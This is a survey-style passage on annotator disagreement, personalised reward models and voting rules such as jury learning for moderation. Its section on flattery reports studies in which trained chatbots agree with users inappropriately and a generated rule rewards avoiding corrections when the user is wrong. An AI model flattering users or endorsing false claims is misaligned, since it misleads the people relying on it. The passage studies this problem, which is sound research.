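In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets whose builders had kept each annotator's answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies, and four annotators per pair said which reply they preferred and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different replies, leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Disputed pairs made up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24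 percent of HelpSteer2.

The researchers developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset, and three of them then classified 50 more pairs from each. They could assign several causes to a pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
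| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

They conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes by reading the replies and didn't ask the annotators to choose again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68 percent of their choices. Someone may prefer the long reply today and the short one next week, so some of the disagreement about length could come from inconsistency.

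The researchers also trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. A good model would predict a wide gap between the two replies' scores where annotators agreed and a narrow one where they were split. One model, trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed and 1.34 where some significantly preferred one reply and some the other. Training Bradley–Terry models on every annotator's answer instead of the majority's made them less confident generally, without teaching them which pairs divide people. On MultiPref, the average predicted probability of the favoured reply fell from 79 to 67 percent for agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 percent for pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

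Using the size of the predicted gap to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing, with a ROC AUC of 0.44 to 0.49. Models that predicted a mean and variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and one that predicted the share of annotators giving each rating reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models picked the preferred reply about as accurately as before. The earlier mean-and-variance method by Siththaranjan and colleagues reached only 0.55 and 0.57 and was much worse at picking the preferred reply. Predicting a distribution of scores therefore helps to find disputed pairs, but these models still missed many.

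### Whose choices, and between which replies

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 these people held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, on subjects they chose themselves. They rated up to four replies to their first message on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". An identifier links each rating to the person's background, values and description of how an AI should behave.

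The models' ranking depended on whom the researchers asked. One model dropped seven places when they counted only participants in Asia, and another rose seven places when they counted only those in Africa. In a simulation, they let small groups choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. Compared with representative groups of 100, groups of 100 white Americans picked models that suited the whole American sample better on average but suited its non-white members worse. Even the most popular model among the Americans had only a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three others picked at random.

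Each PRISM participant wrote their own messages, so the dataset rarely shows how different people judge the same replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset that fills this gap. Its annotators live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
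| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per message | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 messages |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

Its designers were also concerned about which replies annotators see. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want religious comfort, but can't choose it if every reply is secular. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found a wide range of preferences. The English replies of 21 models matched the values of only 41 percent of these people. When a model wrote four replies independently, at least one expressed traditional values 15 percent of the time on average. Asking it to write all four together and make them represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent.

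They then tested whether chatbots could learn particular values from such replies, using a language model in place of annotators who held those values. Chatbots fine-tuned on independently written replies expressed the intended values better than before in little more than half of comparisons, about the rate expected by chance. Those fine-tuned on the deliberately varied replies did so in roughly 70 to 90 percent. High agreement in preference data may therefore mean only that the replies were too similar for annotators to disagree about them.

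### Scores for groups and individuals

If the data include identifiers, developers can fit a score for each person. The usual designs, like the annotator models described earlier, share most of the model across people and learn a few numbers for each person. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's score into a shared part and a personal part, so that they could remove the personal part and see what it contributed.

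For 200 Community Alignment annotators, with a median of 225 comparisons each, an existing reward model predicted new comparisons with 64 percent accuracy, and the common part raised this to 67 percent. Removing the personal parts made no measurable difference overall. They didn't help even the annotators with the most data, and they lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for new people with only five comparisons. They also brought no reliable gain on PRISM.

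The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. On artificial data in which users often wanted opposite things, a person's own score predicted their choices 40 percentage points more accurately than another person's score did. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They acknowledge that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. The method also relied on a fixed description of each reply, taken from a reward model built to give one score for everybody, and this description may leave out details that people disagree about. An earlier method, LoRe, did worse than the existing reward model in the same tests, and its published results were too high because of a bug in the data preparation.

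Inconsistency probably isn't the whole explanation. If people repeat 68 percent of their choices, a model that always predicted someone's usual choice would be right about 80 percent of the time, so an accuracy of 67 percent would leave room for improvement.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised training with 530 participants from the original PRISM study, two years later. They talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Three were versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of these had trained directly on PRISM choices, with no separate reward model. One used everyone's choices together, and the other also learned a vector for each participant. The fourth chatbot had a description of the user in its prompt and ran on either a small or a larger Llama model, depending on the participant.

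| Version | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating compared with the original model (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0% | – |
| Untrained small or larger model with a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on everyone's choices produced three quarters of the improvement in ratings, and personal vectors added about 1.5 points. The trained versions also wrote longer replies, which participants tended to prefer. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personal version kept a clear advantage over the original model, but much of the shared version's advantage disappeared. The raw ratings may therefore slightly understate the benefit of personal training.

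Evidence for group scores is weaker. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that reward models fitted to groups of annotators matched each group's choices better. However, it describes the work as preliminary and leaves open whether the gain justifies the extra computing. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge how well replies suited particular users, but the models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings.

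### Flattery, entrenched views and privacy

A score fitted to someone who likes agreement will reward a chatbot for agreeing. In the PRISM-X experiment, training increased flattery and unwarranted agreement by half a point on a ten-point scale, and participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of this behaviour. The increase is a combined figure for the two trained versions, so it doesn't show that personal training increases this behaviour more than shared training does.

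Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that people's choices favour agreement only weakly. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 11, 9 and 1.5 percentage points, with the smallest gap in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims, which is appropriate. Adding a short profile of the user to the prompt had a clearer effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models (range 0.3 to 21). Someone else's profile made little difference. The users were fictional and the messages deliberately invited agreement, so the rates in ordinary use may be quite different.

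Personal scores could also entrench people's views. Someone who picks replies that support their politics will get more of them and have fewer chances to pick others. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls excessive agreement the best-documented risk of personalisation and warns of deeper effects on what people know and believe. A shared score isn't neutral either, because it can give everyone replies that reflect the majority's politics.

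Developers can reduce both risks by letting personal scores affect only length, layout and technical level, while keeping one standard for facts and safety. Judging by the causes in *Diverging Preferences*, this would still address many of the disagreements. The separation won't be perfect, since cutting detail can also remove an unwelcome fact.

Privacy is harder to protect. *SoK* (2026), a review of robot security, describes how anyone who can run a robot tuned to one person can infer that person's preferences from its behaviour. A personal chatbot could reveal its user's preferences in the same way. But if a design stores only a few numbers per person, those numbers are easy to keep separate and delete. Developers can also ask users for their preferences instead of inferring them. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods based on explicit ratings or stated wishes at 74 out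 of 100 on average, compared with 53 for methods that use chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

### Shared scores, personal scores and written standards

One shared score is the sensible default where people mostly want the same thing, such as a correct answer to a factual question. It requires the least data from each person, and current personalized scores predict people's choices little better, if at all. Developers who use a shared score should still keep the annotators' identifiers and check which groups it serves badly.

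Personal scores are most useful for matters of style, once someone has made enough choices to show a pattern. Often it is simpler to let users state a preference, such as for short answers. Group scores need less data from each person, but they will be wrong for many members unless group membership is closely tied to the preference, as the language people speak is to the language they want replies in.

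For refusals and dangerous requests, a written standard that annotators apply is better than either kind of score, for the same reasons as in content moderation. But a standard doesn't remove the need to merge opinions. Halpern and colleagues note that a "constitution", a list of principles for a chatbot, is itself made by combining people's views, and that somebody has to decide what happens when its principles conflict.

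The wording of scoring rules can also have side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. The rule for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small chatbot trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent when the rules favoured the opposite values. Nobody had asked for flattery, although the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

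In the college example, a written rule could require the chatbot to mention financial aid whenever someone asks about paying for college. The chatbot could also ask whether students need aid and give the information only to those who do.

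## Reaching one decision from many predicted opinions

A platform either removes a comment or leaves it up. Even if a model correctly predicts all five annotators' answers to comment 2, the platform still has to turn two "toxic" and three "not toxic" answers into one action. Keeping the answers separate only postpones merging them, but it lets the team choose the merging rule and change it later without collecting new labels. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses the term "virtual democracy" for systems that feed people's predicted preferences into a voting rule.

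The choice of rule matters, because the same five predictions can lead to different outcomes.

| Rule | Result for comment 2 |
|---|---|
| Majority of the predicted answers | Stays up, by 3 votes to 2 |
| Threshold of one third, if leaving a toxic comment up is twice as bad as removing a harmless one | Removed, because 0.4 is above the threshold |
| Double weight for D and E, if the comment attacks their group | Removed, by 4 votes to 3 |
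| Referral of all 3–2 splits | Goes to a moderator |
| A separate answer for each user | Hidden from D and E, visible to A, B and C |

### Counting, weighting and referring

Even under majority rule, a team must decide how to combine the predictions, because an annotator model outputs probabilities. Suppose it gives A, B and C a 40 percent chance each of calling a comment toxic, and D and E 90 percent each. Rounding each probability to an answer gives two "toxic" votes out of five, so the result is "not toxic", while averaging the probabilities gives a "toxic" share of 60 percent. If the probabilities are right and the five people answer independently, a real vote would come out "toxic" about 70 percent of the time, so rounding gives the less likely result. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which predicts American voters' choices with language models, describes the same problem.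 A change in a voter's predicted probability has no effect unless the probability crosses 0.5, in which case it changes a whole vote.

People who judge like D and E will also lose every vote of this kind. Proportional rules address this by considering a series of decisions together, so that a group with 40 percent of the votes gets its way in roughly 40 percent of the decisions. That might suit a committee choosing projects, but is less suited to moderation. If comments 2 and 3 are nearly identical, the platform would remove one and keep the other to be fair to the annotators, which would be hard to explain to the people who wrote them.

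A more direct remedy is to give extra weight to the people affected. On comment 2, D and E win if each of their votes counts for more than 1.5 of the others' votes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) justifies such weights as a way to stop a large group with little at stake from automatically overriding a smaller one that bears the consequences. But it also notes that stakes are hard to measure and that people may exaggerate them. If a right is not supposed to be open to trading, it should be set in the rules before anyone votes.

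Giving each user a separate answer avoids the vote. This works for a filter that hides swearing from people who dislike it, but not for a comment that publishes someone's address, because the harm comes from other people reading it. Fleisig and colleagues argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that personalisation changes the problem without removing it, since somebody still has to decide when personalisation is appropriate. Their example is a system that supports misinformation because a user believes it.

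Whether to refer a comment with a split vote to a person depends on what the platform wants from its moderators. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) extends the loss calculation for leaving or removing a comment with a third option, asking a person, which has a fixed loss. Its main example assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly removing a comment, 5 to wrongly leaving it up, and 0.5 to referral.

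| Share who find the comment toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of referral | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Leave up |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Refer |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Remove or refer |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Remove |

Referral saves 0.3 on a comment that a fifth of people object to, and nothing on one that splits people evenly. Under these assumptions, the most disputed comments aren't the ones most worth a moderator's time. A platform that wants people to settle questions of value would have to refer evenly split comments even though doing so saves nothing.

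Finding disputed comments and reducing costs also require different signals. Yadav tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments with known shares of "toxic" answers. The classifier's confidence was unrelated to how much annotators disagreed (correlation −0.04). When Yadav also asked it about six kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults, and measured how uncertain those answers were, the correlation rose to 0.60. For reducing costs, however, the classifier's confidence was the better signal, and the six extra answers were hardly better than referring comments at random. Yadav attributes this advantage to a lucky pattern in the classifier's errors, and recommends calculating the expected cost directly if calibrated probabilities are available. On a hate speech dataset, the six answers identified disputed comments barely better than chance.

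Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, looked for disputed posts by having a language model judge each one from five viewpoints, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression and following the law. They paid particular attention to posts where the five verdicts differed although the reasons were similar. Their classification correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.34 for a simple measure of how evenly the five verdicts split. The gain is modest, and the method would still miss many disputed posts.

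A person's decision doesn't necessarily end the dispute either. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, different moderators took opposite actions on the same comment or post. Bots were involved in almost half of these disputes. In 93 percent of the disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person restored something the bot had removed. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The communities had all chosen to publish their records and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

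### How jury learning works

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system in which the developer has to state whose opinions count. It works like this:

1. The developer allots the seats on a jury, 12 by default, using characteristics that the dataset records. Six seats might go to women and six to men, or two to Black women in particular.
2. For each seat, the system draws a random annotator with those characteristics from the dataset.
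3. An annotator model predicts how each of these jurors would rate the comment. It combines the text with a vector for the juror and vectors for the juror's groups.
4. The system averages the 12 predicted ratings. If the answers are yes or no, it takes a majority vote.
5. It draws new jurors and repeats the procedure, 100 times in the main experiment. The verdict is the median of the 100 results.

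Taking the median of many averages, or "median of means", keeps a few unusual jurors or bad predictions from determining the result. It can't correct an error that affects most jurors. The system also reports how many juries reached each verdict, so a developer can see, for example, that 85 percent of them found a comment toxic.

The allotment of jury seats can depend on the comment. A developer might fix the makeup of six seats and give the other six to women when a comment is about sexual harassment. The system can also search for the smallest change in the allotment that would reverse a verdict, which Gordon and colleagues call a "counterfactual jury".

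### Twelve seats for comment 2

Suppose that everyone in a large dataset judges comment 2 either as A, B and C do or as D and E do. A jury with five seats for people like D and E leaves the comment up by seven votes to five. With six such seats the vote is tied, and with seven the verdict becomes "toxic". For the first jury, the system would report that changing the verdict requires giving two more seats to people like D and E.

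If the dataset records only age, gender and the like, though, the developer can allot seats only by group, not by opinion, which has much less effect on the verdict. Suppose again that 60 percent of younger people and 20 percent of older people would call the comment toxic. A jury of six younger and six older people then has 4.8 "toxic" votes on average. With ten younger people the average is 6.4, but only 48 percent of such juries would have the seven votes needed for a majority. The median jury would find the comment toxic only if younger people held at least 11 of the 12 seats.

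Orlikowski and colleagues later found that age, gender, race and education add little to what a model learns from a person's own answers. This weakens the way jury learning has the developer allot seats more than it weakens the predictions, because every juror is a real annotator whose answers the model has seen. Gordon and colleagues' results fit this. When predicting individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier trained on merged ratings was off by 0.90 points on average. A version of their model that knew only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, and the full model was off by 0.61, so most of the improvement came from knowing the individual.

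A team could allot seats by something closer to the judgement, such as annotators' past answers on similar comments or whether they think toxic content is a problem online. This would give the team more control over the verdict, which makes it more important to say who decided how to allot the seats and why.

### The test with moderators

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, nearly all from the chat platform Discord, to design juries for an imaginary social media platform. Each moderator saw sample comments and then allotted 12 seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed only 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

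The moderators chose juries that were far more varied than the dataset's annotators, who were 74 percent white. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as large on the juries as among the annotators. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and most gave extra seats to groups attacked in the sample comments.

The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 percent of comments. Two annotators picked at random disagreed on these comments 46 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for comments whose classification stayed the same. The model also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 points against 1.05 for the standard classifier.

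The 13.6 percent can't all be attributed to the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed the model as well as the panel. A more accurate model would probably have changed some classifications even with a jury that resembled the dataset's annotators. Running the jury model once with such a jury would have separated the two effects. The test also didn't measure whether the changed decisions were better. Nobody used the juries on a real platform, and there was no agreed standard for judging the decisions. Xu and Jurgens find this gap across the field, where most fairness evaluations describe differences between groups but include no argument for what a fair result would be.

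The jury learning model also predicted ordinary merged ratings better than the standard classifier. For 550 panels of ten annotators, its error in predicting the panel's average rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. However, only the jury learning model was given the identities of the ten people on each panel. The result shows that the makeup of a small panel strongly influences its average, but not that jury learning would better predict the average of an unknown panel.

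A clearer benefit is that the jury model's errors differed less between groups of annotators. The standard classifier was off by 1.12 points for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the jury model was off by 0.65 and 0.62.

### Asking the group that a comment targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein point out in *When the Majority is Wrong* that a person choosing a jury by hand may fail to notice whom a comment attacks, or may pick jurors who share their own views. Their system automates the choice. One language model lists the groups the comment might harm. A second predicts the ratings of annotators who belong to those groups, using their background and their answers to a short survey about online content. If the predicted ratings differ from the majority's, the system can flag the comment for a moderator.

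The predictions for the targeted group's average rating were off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model that used no information about the annotators. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the system identified exactly the right groups for 58 percent and at least partly the right ones for 81 percent. The 0.59 error does not reflect these mistakes, because the researchers compared the predictions with ratings by members of whichever group the system had identified. Each comment had only five annotators, so a group's average could come from just one or two people.

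Another difficulty with deferring to the targeted group is that the groups the system named included racists, as well as teenagers and millennials. A comment condemning racists targets them, but few platforms would want racists to have the deciding vote on it. So the team needs a list of groups whose judgement deserves extra weight, and it can't get the reasons for that list from a model. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein acknowledge that comments setting two groups against each other are also difficult.

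They suggest using the predictions to find comments on which a team should consult more members of the group, but warn against treating the predictions as a replacement for those people. They also predict how much members disagree, to avoid presenting a group as having one opinion.

### Who chooses the jury

The obvious objection to jury learning is that whoever allots the seats can choose the verdict. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They propose that platforms publish their juries and let anyone try other allotments. They also recommend involving the people affected, who could object to a jury much as lawyers in American courts can object to a juror's removal.

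Majority voting has the same weakness, because whoever recruits the annotators determines how much each group's views count, usually without meaning to, and users rarely learn who the annotators were. Fleisig and colleagues place possible decision rules on a range from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", where only some people's views count. A medical task belongs near the expert-driven end and a community's rules near the democratic end. They argue that an explicit choice is easier to contest than a majority vote adopted by default. This is right, but publishing the choice helps only if someone outside the company has the power to change the jury.

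A predicted jury may not persuade users either. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users invented decisions on divisive posts, which they attributed at random to contractors, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. On a scale from 5 to 25, participants rated the legitimacy of expert panels about 1.7 points higher than that of juries and 1.8 points higher than that of algorithms. Juries and algorithms did not differ significantly. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had supposedly made it. Participants were rating juries of real users, and a predicted jury might well do worse because it is itself an algorithm.

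A company could also try to avoid blame for an unpopular removal by presenting it as the jurors' decision. Gordon and colleagues raise this risk and insist that the organisation using a classifier remains responsible for its decisions.

### Groups treated as uniform

A jury with two seats for Black women may suggest that Black women are interchangeable. Jury learning reduces this problem by modelling individuals, drawing new jurors for each jury and showing where each juror stands within the group. It also does not allow an allotment if the dataset has too few annotators of the requested kind. The researchers left out about 4 percent of the moderators' seats for this reason.

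The final verdict still hides the variation, as it does under majority voting. If 48 of 100 juries would have decided the other way, a platform that publishes only the median gives users the same false impression of agreement as a single label. Publishing the split would correct this with no extra work.

### Predicted votes and consent

The jurors never see the comment, so they can't discuss it, change their minds or refuse to serve. Someone who agreed to rate 20 comments may not have agreed to let a model predict their opinion of millions of others. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) calls this "simulation without participation" and warns that institutions may prefer it because asking people is slower and more expensive. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which simulated participants from short profiles, concludes that its results are evidence against using them in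 place of the public in policy decisions.

The objection also applies to majority voting, because an ordinary classifier predicts what most annotators would have said about a new comment without anyone asking them. But a jury is also presented as representing particular people. "Six of the eight women on the jury found this acceptable" sounds like their approval, although none of them has read the comment.

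No platform can convene 12 people for every comment, so the realistic alternative to a predicted vote is usually another prediction or a written rule. People can still help decide how the predictions are made and used. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) recommends that communities help decide whose behaviour a simulation models and which outcomes it measures, and that they have a formal way to contest the results. It distinguishes this from asking for comments once the work is finished. For moderation, members of the affected groups could help allot the jury seats, and a platform could give real juries a random sample of comments to see how often their verdicts match the predicted ones. Using predicted verdicts to hide a comment until someone appeals is easier to defend than using them to ban its author.

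### Cost and explanation

Computing power is a small part of the extra expense of jury learning. Based on training times reported in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), jury learning takes roughly two to four hours to train on a single graphics card for the toxicity dataset. The paper's own model trained about twice as fast and predicted ratings as well or better. The larger expense, which majority voting avoids, is obtaining a dataset with annotator identifiers, background information and enough people from every group that might need a seat on the jury, and protecting those people's privacy.

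With jury learning, a developer can state who sat on the jury and which changes to its membership would have reversed the verdict. A classifier trained on majority labels does not provide this information. But nobody can say in plain terms why the jury learning model predicts that a particular juror will object. Someone whose comment is removed learns that the model predicted seven of 12 jurors would find it toxic, and can dispute the choice of jurors but not their reasons, because the jurors never gave any. Under a written policy, a moderator can name the rule that the comment broke, and the commenter can respond to that.
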